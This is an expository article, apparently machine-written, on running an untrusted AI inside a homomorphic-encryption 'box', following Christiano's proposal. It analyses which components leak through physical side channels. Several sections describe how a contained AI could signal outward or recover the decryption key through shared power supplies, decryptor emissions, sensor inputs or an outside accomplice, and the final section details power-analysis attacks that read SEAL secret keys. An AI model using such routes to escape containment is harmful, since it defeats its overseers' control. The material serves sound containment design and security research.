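# Components that handle plaintext near a homomorphic evaluator

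## Running a program under encryption, and why the emissions should say nothing

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data. The owner of some data encrypts it and sends the resulting ciphertext to another computer. That computer adds, multiplies or does longer calculations on the ciphertext without being able to read it, and returns a second ciphertext, which the owner decrypts to get the answer. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any computation. Cryptographers had no candidate for such a scheme until Craig Gentry proposed one in 2009.

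Homomorphic encryption is ordinarily used to delegate computation. A hospital, for example, could rent computing power without showing its patients' records to the company that owns the machines. A less ordinary use is containment: a computer that can run a program it cannot read might also run a dangerous one, such as an AI that nobody trusts, without revealing anything about it. The case for containment is strong only for the machine that computes on ciphertexts, and it depends heavily on what else that machine holds.

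### The four algorithms

A homomorphic scheme consists of four algorithms.

| Algorithm | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | A security parameter (a number that sets how hard the scheme is to break) and fresh randomness | A secret key and an evaluation key |
| Encryption | A message, a key and fresh randomness | A ciphertext |
| Evaluation | The evaluation key, a computation f and ciphertexts of its inputs | A ciphertext of f's result |
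| Decryption | The secret key and a ciphertext | The message |

Whoever has the secret key can read everything. The evaluation key is public, although key generation makes it from the secret key. The evaluator, meaning the hardware and software that compute on ciphertexts, needs the evaluation key to multiply ciphertexts and keep errors small. Some schemes let anyone encrypt with a public key, while others require the secret key for encryption. This difference matters little here because, as Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of the assumptions behind FHE, any secret-key homomorphic scheme can be converted into a public-key one.

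Encryption uses randomness to make two encryptions of the same message look unrelated, so an onlooker cannot compile a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings.

So far only the data is secret, because the evaluator needs the computation f in unencrypted form to perform it. The operator can also hide a program by treating it as data. Let f be an interpreter, a public program that takes another program's code and carries it out one instruction at a time. The operator encrypts the dangerous program's code together with its inputs, and the evaluator runs the interpreter on the ciphertext. This produces an encryption of the program's output.

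An ordinary processor tests a bit and jumps to one instruction or another. The evaluator has only an encryption of the bit, so it computes both alternatives, x and y, and combines them as bit·x + (1 − bit)·y, all under encryption. To read from an encrypted memory address, it has to work through every address the program might have meant. It also cannot detect when a loop has finished, so it runs the loop a number of times that the operator set beforehand. This is all very slow, but it makes the sequence of operations the same for every program of a given length, which matters for the machine's emissions.

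### A ciphertext with a deliberate error in it

Most current schemes rest on Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem of finding a hidden list of numbers from linear equations that are each slightly wrong. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) gives the basic ciphertext of one such scheme, TFHE, as a pair (a, b) with

b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q).

Here s is the secret key, a list of numbers, each 0 or 1 in TFHE. The list a has the same length, and the encrypting party draws it at random for each ciphertext and leaves it readable. The product a·s multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The message m is a small whole number, and the factor Δ scales it well above the error e, a small random number also drawn anew each time. "Mod q" means all arithmetic wraps around at q, as a clock does at twelve.

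To decrypt, the key holder computes b − a·s, which leaves Δm + e, and rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ. This gives the right message as long as the error e stays below Δ/2. Without the error, an attacker who knew enough messages and their ciphertexts could find the secret key s by solving linear equations.

Adding two ciphertexts adds their messages. Given (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the evaluator forms (a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂), and

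b₁ + b₂ = (a₁ + a₂)·s + Δ(m₁ + m₂) + (e₁ + e₂) (mod q),

which has the form of a ciphertext of m₁ + m₂. A toy case, far too small to be secure, shows it in numbers. Let q = 64, Δ = 16 and s = (1, 0, 1). An encryption of 1 with a = (10, 33, 7) and error 2 has b = 17 + 16 + 2 = 35. An encryption of 2 with a = (50, 5, 20) and error −1 has b = 70 + 32 − 1 = 101, which wraps around to 37. Their sum is (60, 38, 27) with b = 72, or 8 after wrapping. The key holder computes 8 − 87 = −79, which is 49 modulo 64, and the nearest multiple of 16 is 48, or three times Δ. So the message is 3. Whoever did the addition had no need of s.

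Adding ciphertexts also adds their errors. Multiplication requires extra steps and makes the errors grow faster. Once the error exceeds Δ/2, the ciphertext decrypts to the wrong message. Gentry's remedy was bootstrapping, in which the evaluator runs the decryption algorithm homomorphically on a ciphertext whose error has grown. To do this, it needs an encryption of the secret key, which the evaluation key must include. The result is a new ciphertext of the same message with a smaller error, so the computation can continue indefinitely.

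### Security as a guessing game

Semantic security guarantees that no efficient observer without the secret key can tell the encryptions of two chosen messages apart. Cryptographers define it by a game, which Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan set out in a form that suits homomorphic schemes. A referee generates a secret key, gives the attacker the matching public information (including the evaluation key) and picks a hidden bit. The attacker names two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The referee returns an encryption of m₀ if the bit is 0 and of m₁ if it is 1. The attacker may request as many such encryptions as its running time allows, always under the same hidden bit, and finally guesses the bit.

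The attacker's advantage is

|Pr[guess is 1, when the bit is 0] − Pr[guess is 1, when the bit is 1]|.

The advantage is 0 for an attacker who guesses by tossing a coin and 1 for an attacker who always answers correctly. The scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in the security parameter λ has negligible advantage, meaning the advantage falls below 1/λᶜ for every constant c once λ is large enough.

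The attacker chooses both messages. One can be the source code of a dangerous program and the other a program that does nothing, and the attacker still cannot tell which of them a given ciphertext contains. This follows from the LWE assumption that the pairs (a, a·s + e) look like pairs of random numbers to any efficient observer. Adding Δm to a number that looks random gives another number that looks random, so such an observer cannot learn anything about the message from the ciphertext.

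### Christiano's box

Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using this guarantee to contain an AI. In his scenario, someone presents the design of a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal is probably indifferent to people and would do enormous harm if released, but it may be clever enough to rewrite itself into an AI that passes an automatic test of friendliness. The operators want the rewritten version without exposing themselves to Hal.

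Christiano did not think it was enough to give Hal no output that a human will read, because Hal still needs a computer to run on, and computation produces electromagnetic radiation and heat. He found it hard to say "what a superintelligence could do with such a channel". The worry is plausible because a program that controls when its processor works hard also has some control over when the processor draws power and radiates, and a nearby receiver could pick up the pattern.

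In Christiano's scheme, the operators encrypt Hal and run it homomorphically with an encrypted output channel. After a set time, they destroy Hal. They then run the friendliness test on its output, still under encryption, and decrypt a single bit indicating whether it passed. If it failed, they do nothing more. If it passed, they run the new AI homomorphically and decrypt only the message it produces.

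Readers of the post mostly criticized the friendliness test. Christiano agreed that certifying friendliness is probably very difficult, and in the discussion he called the test the weak point of the scheme. He regarded the quarantine as the real contribution and thought it had other uses. For example, one could ask a boxed AI a question with a unique, checkable answer and look at the output only if it passes the check. He claimed that an AI run under this quarantine, "sufficiently isolated from the private key" (the secret key), has no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world.

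### From a readable emission to a broken cipher

His reason takes two sentences in the original and is worth spelling out. Let c be the encrypted program with its encrypted inputs, and ek the evaluation key. Every value that appears in the evaluator, at every step, results from a fixed public computation on c and ek. The emissions, meaning everything physical that the machine gives off (radiation, power draw, heat, sound, timing), depend on those values and on physical noise r, such as thermal jitter, which has nothing to do with the program. So

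emissions = L(c, ek, r)

for some function L. It can be as revealing as one likes. It might report the voltage on every wire at every nanosecond. All that the argument asks of L is that it take no other input and that a computer can calculate it, or draw samples from it, in reasonable time.

Now suppose that some efficient observer D can tell from the emissions whether the machine is running Hal or a harmless program of equal size. Say D announces "Hal" with a probability that differs by ε between the two cases. Then anyone can use D to attack the encryption:

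1. Take the evaluation key ek from the referee.
2. Submit Hal's code and the harmless program's code as the two messages, and receive the ciphertext c of one of them.
3. Draw some noise r and calculate L(c, ek, r), which simulates the machine's emissions.
4. Hand the simulated emissions to D, and turn D's verdict into a guess at the hidden bit.

If the referee encrypted Hal, D gets exactly what it would have picked up from a machine running Hal, and the same holds for the harmless program. The attacker's advantage is therefore exactly ε. Semantic security makes ε negligible, so no such observer exists. Instead of writing the simulation, the attacker could buy the same model of computer, feed it c and put an antenna beside it.

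The guarantee doesn't depend on how intelligent Hal is, because Hal enters the argument only as one of the two messages, and the guarantee covers all messages. If Hal tries to send a signal by accessing its memory in a rhythm, the interpreter still fixes the order of memory accesses, and the bits on the wires are still ciphertext bits. Hal determines the messages inside those ciphertexts but doesn't control the random a and e that disguise them.

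The observer D can be anything that runs efficiently, including a radio receiver, a person in the next room or a chain of physical events. If the building caught fire only when Hal was in the machine, a smoke alarm could serve as D and win the game. Secure encryption rules out such effects, so it is a guarantee of safety as well as secrecy. The machine's emissions don't need to be suppressed. Even if it radiated its entire memory to the street, a listener would learn only the ciphertext, which the attacker in the game already has.

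Cryptographers usually treat physical leakage as a threat. In *Physically Observable Cryptography*, Micali and Reyzin (2003) pointed out that attackers can use electromagnetic fields and power consumption to break mathematically sound systems, and they modelled security against an adversary who gets whatever the execution leaks. Work in this tradition often has to limit the leakage. According to *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, one limit that Micali and Reyzin introduced is that a run may leak any function of the bits it accesses, but nothing about the bits it doesn't access. Such limits are needed because the leaking machine holds a secret. An evaluator that holds no secret doesn't need them, and L may depend on every bit it stores.

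### What has to be true for the argument to work

The encryption relies on the assumption that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard. Regev showed that LWE is hard on average if certain lattice problems (problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For speed, most practical schemes use structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which polynomials replace long lists of unrelated numbers. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members saw the results in advance, described the consequences in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of polynomials of degree n, over a common family of rings, the running time grows roughly as n to the power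 log n, far more slowly than an exponential.

Nobody can use this attack against deployed systems. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest parameters of the current US post-quantum standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that those standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1024, and the attack gains an advantage only at extremely large degrees. Homomorphic schemes have a smaller safety margin, since their ring degrees are commonly in the thousands or tens of thousands. The attack is probably still hopeless against them, but the estimates for the standards do not establish that. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said the result affects the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS but not the much slower GSW, which uses plain LWE, in remarks that appear in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin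 Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*.

The lattice papers were good news for plain LWE. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, according to its statement, which appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). CIRG also considers the findings meaningful evidence for mainstream unstructured systems. The weaknesses in other internet cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced on December 5, 2026 are unrelated to the lattice papers. Someone who wanted to contain a dangerous program, and cared more about the guarantee than about speed, would have reason to use plain LWE throughout.

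Circular security is a separate and in some ways more awkward assumption. In the guessing game the attacker makes up both messages without knowing the secret key, so security in that game doesn't guarantee the safety of a ciphertext that contains the key, which is what bootstrapping publishes. A scheme can be secure in the ordinary sense and still fail completely here. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan give the standard example, which alters a secure scheme so that encryption outputs the secret key when the message equals it. No attacker in the ordinary game would trigger this flaw, but a single circular encryption would reveal the key.

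That example is artificial, and nobody has found such a flaw in the main FHE schemes or proved that none exists. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan call it embarrassing that, more than a decade after Gentry, the field still has to assume circular security for the LWE-based schemes. They reduced the assumptions behind several leading schemes to one, which they named circLWE, and proved a weaker linear version of it from ordinary LWE. Their results do not carry over directly to the ring-based schemes that people use in practice. Two years later Yang, Yu and Susilo (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security from LWE*, still took circular-secure LWE as the assumption that even basic FHE requires. There are theoretical ways to avoid assuming circular security. One construction, which the cryptologists' association IACR (2023) announced, uses functional encryption, in which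 each key reveals one function of the data.

A box has a simpler solution, at least in theory, which is to use a "leveled" scheme. These schemes handle computations up to a depth that the operator chooses in advance, and their security can rest on LWE alone. Their keys and ciphertexts grow with the depth. The depth limit might be inconvenient for a general-purpose service, but the operator of a box has to fix the running time in advance anyway.

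Encryption doesn't hide a program's length or how long it runs. Christiano wrote that the evaluator learns nothing about the program "except how long the source is". The security game compares messages of equal length, so the operator has to pad the program to a standard size. The run also has to last for a standard number of steps. If the evaluator stopped as soon as Hal finished, Hal could send a message to anyone timing the run by choosing when to finish. An evaluator without the secret key can't tell when Hal has finished, so it would stop early only if somebody decrypted a "done" signal and acted on it.

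The argument also applies only to efficient observers, meaning those limited to a feasible amount of computation. A ciphertext does contain its message, and an observer with unlimited computing power could extract it. A superintelligent observer faces the same limit as any other, though it might discover a faster algorithm, which would mean the hardness assumption was false. Somebody could also store the emissions now and analyze them decades later with better methods. This is less serious for a box than for state secrets, since the main concern is what Hal can do while it runs.

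The premise that the evaluator holds nothing else concerns a building and its wiring more than mathematics. If the secret key s sits in a chip on the same circuit board, the emissions are L(c, ek, r, s), and the reduction fails at step 3 because the attacker does not have s. D might then be able to tell Hal from the harmless program without contradicting anything cryptographers believe about LWE. The same is true if the board holds the randomness that went into c, or any decrypted part of Hal's output. Christiano's condition that the run be "sufficiently isolated" from the key covers the first case, but he did not specify what distance, shielding or layout would be sufficient, and the scheme needs machines that make the keys, encrypt Hal and decrypt the result.

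## Which components the argument leaves out

The argument fails if a chip on the evaluator's own circuit board holds the secret key. It can also fail if the key is on another machine that shares something physical with the evaluator, such as a power supply. If the computer that decrypts the evaluator's results (the decryptor) shares its power supply, the voltage drops a little whenever the decryptor works hard, which slightly changes the evaluator's radiation. Someone who records only the evaluator therefore also picks up the decryptor's activity.

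### The step that fails

Let σ be any state that affects the evaluator's emissions and depends on the secret key or on plaintext, meaning unencrypted data. Here σ is the voltage on the shared supply. On a processor that runs several programs, it could be the contents of a shared cache. With c, ek and r as before (the ciphertext, the evaluation key and physical noise), we have

emissions = L(c, ek, r, σ).

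Step 3 of the reduction, in which the attacker simulates the emissions, now requires σ. But σ depends on the key, which the referee keeps, or on the message the attacker is trying to identify. If the attacker makes up a value for σ, the observer D receives emissions unlike those of the real machine, and its verdict may be uninformative. Buying the same model of computer doesn't help, because the attacker would also need a decryptor containing the same key.

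A failed reduction doesn't prove that there is a usable leak. The signal on the shared power supply might be too faint to read. But the cryptographic argument no longer rules out a leak, so whether the signal is readable depends on filters and distance and has to be measured.

The failure suggests a test for any component, which is whether someone could produce its emissions from public material alone. Public material means the ciphertexts, the evaluation key, any public encryption key and the published settings. The component passes if an efficient procedure, called a simulator, can turn this material into emissions that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real ones.

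The argument still works if the simulated emissions only approximately match the real ones. Suppose that, whichever program is in the machine, replacing the real emissions with simulated ones changes the probability that D outputs "Hal" by at most δ. If D has advantage ε on the real machine, its advantage on simulated emissions is at least ε − 2δ, because it loses at most δ for each of the two programs. Running D on simulated emissions is an attack on the encryption, so its advantage there must be negligible. So ε can exceed 2δ by at most a negligible amount.

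An operation's name is a poor guide to whether it passes. Bootstrapping runs the decryption algorithm, but it passes because the encrypted key it uses is already part of ek. An unrelated program on the evaluator's processor also passes, because although it adds its own emissions, the attacker could run it too.

The test also helps assess general warnings about homomorphic encryption. In *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption*, Ghaleb and Buchanan (2025) review its side channels, the physical or timing effects that can reveal a computation's secrets. They argue that homomorphic operations are more exposed because they take so long. This is a reasonable worry for a decryptor but not for an isolated evaluator, since even a month of recordings contains nothing that a simulator couldn't produce from the ciphertext.

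*mmFHE* (2026) describes a system that measures vital signs by radar, and lists what a cloud server learns while processing the encrypted readings. The server sees the number and size of the ciphertexts, the filter settings, the weights of a neural network and the timing of each session. The designers fix all of these before deployment, so anyone could reproduce them. The client does all the decryption. At the protocol level, the server therefore learns nothing private, but the list doesn't cover radiation from the client, which holds the key and the patient's heartbeat data.

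A component that handles secrets can sometimes pass if it adds enough noise. *Tulva* (2026) describes a scheme in which several machines decrypt jointly, and its security proof allows for leaked values of the form u·ê + f, where ê is a secret-dependent error and f is fresh noise. The proof replaces each such value with f alone, which anyone can sample. This works if the spread of f exceeds the largest likely ê by a factor that grows faster than any polynomial in the security parameter. For example, suppose the secret term is 0 or 1 and f is equally likely to be any whole number from minus one million to one million. Adding 1 to f changes the probability of any verdict by at most about one in two million, which is the test's δ.

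A protocol's designer can choose f, but nobody has that kind of control over the noise on a power line. A listener who records the same operation many times can average out much of that noise.

### One ciphertext in two machines

Small numbers make the difference between the evaluator and the decryptor concrete. Let q = 64, Δ = 32, s = (1, 0, 1) and a = (17, 40, 9). With Δ = 32 the message is a single bit. For m = 1 and e = 2,

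b = 26 + 32 + 2 = 60.

The evaluator holds a and b = 60. The decryptor computes b − a·s = 60 − 26 = 34. The nearest multiple of 32 is 32, so the message is 1.

Suppose an antenna picks up only how many of a value's six bits are 1s. This count is the value's Hamming weight, which Ghaleb and Buchanan list among the models that attackers use to predict a chip's power consumption. The evaluator's 60 is 111100 in binary, which has four 1s, and anyone who has the ciphertext can count them without an antenna. The decryptor's 34 is 100010, which has two 1s, but nobody can work out that count from the ciphertext without the key.

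Now let the error be −1, 0 or 1, with both messages and all three errors equally likely. The decryptor can then hold six different values:

| Message | Error | Decryptor's value | In binary | Number of 1-bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 63 | 111111 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 000000 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 000001 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 31 | 011111 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 100000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 33 | 100001 | 2 |

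A count of 0 or 6 means the message is 0, and a count of 2 or 5 means it is 1. A count of 1 is possible with either message, so the count identifies the message in four of the six cases. A listener who guesses at random in the other two has an advantage of 2/3 in the guessing game. Semantic security requires that advantage to be practically zero.

The evaluator's b doesn't help the listener in this way. Because a is random, a·s is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 63, and adding Δm + e only shifts it modulo 64. So b alone is uniform whatever the message is, and the number of 1-bits in it has the same distribution for both messages.

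The decryptor can also leak the key. To compute a·s, it might go through the list a, adding each entry where the key has a 1. The running totals are then 17, 17, 26, which have 2, 2, and 3 1-bits respectively. For this a, each of the eight possible keys gives a different sequence of counts, so a recording of one decryption is enough to find s.

An attacker could try all eight keys in this example without an antenna, so real security needs far larger parameters. Real recordings are also noisier than the exact count used here. The example therefore shows where the information is, but not how hard it is to extract.

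### What each component holds

A box needs several components whose state depends on the secret key, encryption randomness or plaintext. These components generally fail the test.

| Component | Secret it holds | What its leak exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | The secret key and the errors hidden in the public keys | The key, and so every message under it |
| Random-number generator | The seed or the numbers behind keys and ciphertexts | The messages it helped to encrypt, or the key if it served key generation |
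| Encoding | The program and its inputs before encryption | That plaintext |
| Encryption | Plaintext and randomness, plus the key in a secret-key scheme | The plaintext, and possibly the key |
| Decryption | The secret key and the decrypted result | Either or both |
| Output checking | The output, if the check comes after decryption | The output and how the checker handled it |
| Logs | Decrypted values, error messages, times of events | Pieces of plaintext, and clues to the key |
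| Backups | Copies of keys, seeds or plaintext | Everything under a copied key, including old ciphertexts |

Encoding is easy to overlook because it involves no key. It converts data into the form the scheme encrypts, typically a polynomial, and handles every bit of the plaintext. According to *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025), Aydin and colleagues found in 2022 that encoding, decoding and randomization in CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic, can all give a side-channel attacker a trace of the message.

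The random-number generator needs almost as much protection as the key. If someone learns the message and the random error in a ciphertext made with the secret key, they can subtract both from b to get a·s. In the toy example this gives 60 − 32 − 2 = 26, and only the key (1, 0, 1) produces 26. Recovering a longer key takes about as many such equations as the key has entries. Public-key encryption is a good choice for the inputs to a box because the encrypting machine never holds the secret key, so its leaks reveal only messages.

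Output can be checked before or after decryption. In Christiano's scheme, the friendliness test runs under encryption, so the argument covers the machine that runs it, and only the decryption of the final bit remains exposed. The argument leaves out a checker that reads decrypted output, which is also an ordinary program that takes its input from Hal and may have bugs.

An inventory has to include idle storage, including logs and backups. Micali and Reyzin introduced the assumption that only the bits a computation accesses can leak, which would make a stored backup safe. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* objects that this assumption misses leaks from memory not in use, for example in a cold-boot attack, where someone reads what remains in memory chips after the power goes off. The inventory also has to cover copies that nobody made on purpose, such as the memory image that a computer saves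 when a program crashes.

The decryptor's emissions also include what its owner does after decryption. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) describes a malicious server that has only the public keys and can't interfere with key generation or control the client's randomness. The server aims to recover the entire secret key by sending ciphertexts and watching how the client reacts after decrypting them. A client's request to repeat a calculation can depend on the secret as much as radiation does, and it has to pass the same test.

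### Three kinds of harm

An outsider may learn some plaintext, which is the main worry for a hospital that rents computing power. This may matter less for a box, since reading a harmless answer doesn't release anything. But the plaintext that goes into the encryption machine is Hal's own code, and an outsider with a complete recording of it could run Hal elsewhere.

An outsider who recorded the evaluator's ciphertexts and later gets the key can read Hal's code, its inputs and every step of the run. A key leak from a decryptor could therefore release Hal long after the operators have destroyed it.

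The third harm, in which the running program affects the world through plaintext-dependent emissions, can occur without a thief. If Hal chooses the data that a decryptor or checker processes, that machine can become the transmitter that Christiano set out to remove. Decryption, output checking and logging are the main candidates because they handle data that Hal produces while it runs. Hal can't use key generation this way if it finishes before Hal starts. Encryption reads Hal's code as a fixed file without running it, so any pattern in the emissions would have to come from whoever wrote the file.

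Decrypting only a single bit limits this channel, but the channel may still carry more than one bit. In the toy example, 31, 32 and 33 all decrypt to 1, but their binary forms contain five, one and two 1s. Rounding removes the error from the result, but the decryptor's radiation can still depend on the error. In many schemes, the error after a multiplication depends partly on the messages being multiplied, so Hal may have some influence over its size. Hal doesn't know the random errors it started from, which makes deliberate signaling hard, but the guarantee that covers the evaluator doesn't cover this channel.

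### Could Hal find the key itself?

Christiano identified part of the problem in a note at the end of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. He wrote that computations with the key typically leak some data as radiation, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from "sufficiently exhaustive sensor data". This is plausible for an AI that has the sensor data, but Hal runs under encryption and has no antenna to collect it.

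The post *Side-channels* gives a general reason to doubt that Hal could listen in. An attacker outside a computer can use any physical effect to learn what happens inside, but a program inside a deterministic function can't learn about the outside this way, because if the machine computes the function correctly, the result depends only on the explicit inputs. The post's conditions include no clock, no network access and no source of randomness. A homomorphic evaluator can meet them fairly naturally, since it performs a fixed sequence of operations and Hal sees only the messages inside the ciphertexts.

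Readers of the post raised hardware faults as an exception. Its author replied that memory has 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours, and that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took one to three million device-hours. At those rates, the expected number of faults in the whole training run is at most 0.06. A homomorphic run of a comparable program would take much longer and so would have more faults.

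Hal could learn something about the key from faults in the evaluator. Suppose the highest bit of the first entry in a = (17, 40, 9) flips, which turns 17 into 49. The ciphertext now decrypts to 60 − 58 = 2, which rounds to 0, so the message has changed from 1 to 0. If 40 becomes 8 instead, the message stays the same, because the key has a 0 in that place. A program that noticed the change and knew which bit had flipped would learn one bit of the key. But Hal can't see the ciphertext and doesn't know where random faults occur. Even if Hal had the whole key, it couldn't send the key out, since faults are part of the physical noise r and a simulator can reproduce them.

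Hal's realistic route to the key is through its inputs. In Christiano's scenario, Hal gets all the information about the world that it wants. If this includes sound from the building, readings from the building's power meter or radio recordings made near the decryptor, Hal might extract the key from them, and no one would notice because the computation is encrypted. Such inputs also weaken the security guarantee, because they depend on the secret key and the ordinary guessing game doesn't cover key-dependent messages. The operators therefore have to keep any recording of key-handling equipment out of Hal's data.

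Public keys are safer to include, because the attacker in the guessing game may see them before choosing its messages. One reader of Christiano's post worried that Hal could signal to the outside by using its public key to search for messages whose ciphertexts form a recognizable pattern. Christiano replied that Hal can't predict the actual ciphertexts as long as the encryption randomness stays secret, which is another reason to guard the random-number generator.

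The other possibility is an accomplice outside the box, which could be a person or another AI with a receiver near the decryptor. Hal doesn't need to recruit the accomplice or even know that it exists. Once the accomplice has the key and a copy of the ciphertext, it can decrypt the ciphertext regardless of Hal's own abilities.

Christiano suggested two remedies for the "exceptionally paranoid". The first was to run the computations that use the key on a quantum computer, presumably because leaking information from a quantum computation tends to disturb it. The second was to destroy the key and keep only an object that can decrypt an approved output. In the discussion, he said such an object was probably impossible on ordinary computers, but that he had some evidence quantum mechanics would allow it. Operators could not build either remedy at the time.

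### Leaks during encryption

Christiano distinguished the machines more clearly in a later reply to a reader. He said the usual security model treats the computer that encrypts as "a magical computer that doesn't leak information", while the computer that runs the encrypted program can be as imperfect as one likes. The operators would still have to be careful about leaks from encryption, he added. He also said that the cryptography in his post was fine but that he no longer endorsed the proposal.

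In 2023, Lysandre Terrisse, who was planning to build a cryptographic box, applied this division to the 131-B2, a wartime US cipher machine whose radio pulses had given away the messages it was encrypting. Terrisse did not consider this leak a danger to the box, because it arises during encryption and not during evaluation. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) recounts that the plan relied on a quantum encryption scheme that Terrisse later showed to be flawed. The claim about leaks doesn't depend on that scheme.

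The claim is right about algorithms and agrees with the simulation test. But it applies to a physical box only if encryption happens elsewhere, out of reach of both the evaluator's wiring and anyone listening nearby. This is fairly easy to arrange for Hal's code, because the operators can encrypt it in another building, carry the ciphertext over on a disk and switch off the encrypting machine before the run begins. If Hal is to receive fresh data during the run, though, some machine has to encrypt that data while the evaluator is working. If that machine is in the next rack and on the same power supply, a listener can pick up the leak from its encryption at the evaluator.

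## Generating keys and encrypting the program

Before the evaluator can start, some machine has to make the keys and some machine has to encrypt Hal. Both operations fail the simulation test, so only measurement can show how much they leak. Researchers at North Carolina State University have measured both in Microsoft SEAL, a popular open-source library for homomorphic encryption. In each case, a single recording of the machine's power consumption revealed many of the secret values.

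### Making the keys

SEAL's schemes use Ring-LWE, so the secret key s is a polynomial. Key generation starts by drawing its n coefficients at random from −1, 0 and 1. The number n is a power of two and was 4096 in the attacks on key generation. Arithmetic on coefficients is modulo q, and the rule xⁿ = −1 reduces high powers to lower ones, so the product of two polynomials also has n coefficients.

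The generator then draws a polynomial a with random coefficients modulo q and an error polynomial e with small ones. The public key is the pair

p₀ = −(a·s + e), p₁ = a (mod q).

Here too, someone who learned the error e could work out a·s and then get s by dividing by a, which is almost always possible.

The evaluation key consists of similar pairs, each with a secret term added. After the evaluator multiplies two ciphertexts, decrypting the product requires s² as well as s. Pairs that encrypt multiples of s² let the evaluator convert the product into a ciphertext that can be decrypted with s alone. Bootstrapping requires further pairs that encrypt s itself. Each pair has its own a and e, so the generator multiplies the same secret by dozens or hundreds of different public polynomials.

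Multiplying two polynomials of 4096 coefficients directly takes about 16.8 million multiplications. The number theoretic transform (NTT) speeds this up by replacing a polynomial's coefficients with its values at n fixed points, chosen so that xⁿ = −1 at each. The machine then only has to multiply the two polynomials' values point by point.

With n = 2 and q = 17, the two points are 4 and 13, since both square to 16, which is −1 modulo 17. At these points, the secret s = 1 − x has the values 14 and 5, and a = 3 + 2x has the values 11 and 12. Their products are 154 and 60, or 1 and 9 modulo 17, which are the values of 5 − x at the same points. Multiplying the polynomials directly and replacing x² with −1 also gives 5 − x.

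The transform consists of many copies of a small operation called a butterfly, which takes two numbers y and z and a public constant r, and produces y + r·z and y − r·z. In the example, one butterfly with r = 4 turns the coefficients 1 and −1 into 14 and 5. For n = 4096 there are 12 stages of 2048 butterflies each.

The first stage is the weak point because it takes the raw coefficients of s, which are −1, 0 or 1. SEAL stores −1 as q − 1 at this stage. For the first of the primes it uses with n = 4096, q − 1 is 1,053,818,880, which has eight 1s in binary, while 0 has none and 1 has one. A processor's power draw varies with the bits it moves, so the three values are fairly easy to tell apart. Each butterfly in the first stage takes two coefficients, so there are nine possible pairs, and the 2048 butterflies together cover the whole key.

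### Reading the key from one recording

Key generation runs only once for each key, so a listener can't average many recordings of the same key to remove noise. This is weak protection, because the listener only has to choose among nine possibilities at each butterfly and can practise beforehand.

*Exposing Side-Channel Leakage of SEAL Homomorphic Encryption Library* (Aydin and Aysu, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows the SEAL version and its settings and has had access to the device. The attacker first runs the device with known keys and records its power draw, a step called profiling. The attacker trains a classifier on these recordings and then needs one recording of the real key generation. The target device was a microcontroller with a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4F processor running at 12 MHz. The oscilloscope took a billion samples per second, or about 83 per clock cycle.

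Aydin and Aysu compiled SEAL's NTT code without optimization (compiler setting -O0). Cryptography programmers often choose this setting so that the compiler won't undo their precautions. In the resulting code, addition and subtraction are separate functions that load their inputs from memory, and the loading leaks information. Aydin and Aysu trained one neural network on the additions and another on the subtractions. They used 63,000 of their 90,000 recordings for training and 13,500 for the final test. The networks identified the right pair 92% and 94% of the time.

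Multiplying the two networks' scores for each pair improved on both networks and reached 98.3%. In one example, the addition network gave 0.52 to a wrong pair and 0.48 to the right one, while the subtraction network gave them 0.15 and 0.83. The products are about 0.08 and 0.40, so the right pair has the higher combined score.

Full optimization (-O3) removes this leak because the compiler merges the functions and keeps their inputs in the processor's registers. But Aydin and Aysu, in *Leaking Secrets in Homomorphic Encryption with Side-Channel Attacks* (2023), found that the optimized code leaks at a slightly earlier point, when it loads each coefficient for a range check or for the multiplication by r.

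| | Without optimization (-O0) | With full optimization (-O3) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking operations | Addition and subtraction | Range check and multiplication |
| What each network identifies | One of nine pairs | One of three coefficient values |
| Accuracy of the two networks | 92% and 94% | 98.8% and 99.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.3% | 98.6% |

The overall figure for -O3 is a worst case, which Aydin and Aysu got by adding the two error rates.

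An accuracy of 98% still leaves mistakes in a long key. The -O0 figure counts pairs, so on average about 35 of the 2048 pairs would be wrong, and with -O3 about 29 of the 4096 coefficients would be wrong. Aydin and Aysu compiled only the NTT code and did not assemble a complete key. Doing so looks feasible, though, because the classifier's scores show which coefficients are doubtful, and an attacker could treat the few hundred most doubtful ones as unknown. The public key supplies 4096 equations for them, and an LWE problem with so few unknowns and so large a modulus is easy for standard lattice methods. SEAL also transforms the key separately for each of the four primes that make up q, so one recording contains four passes over the same coefficients.

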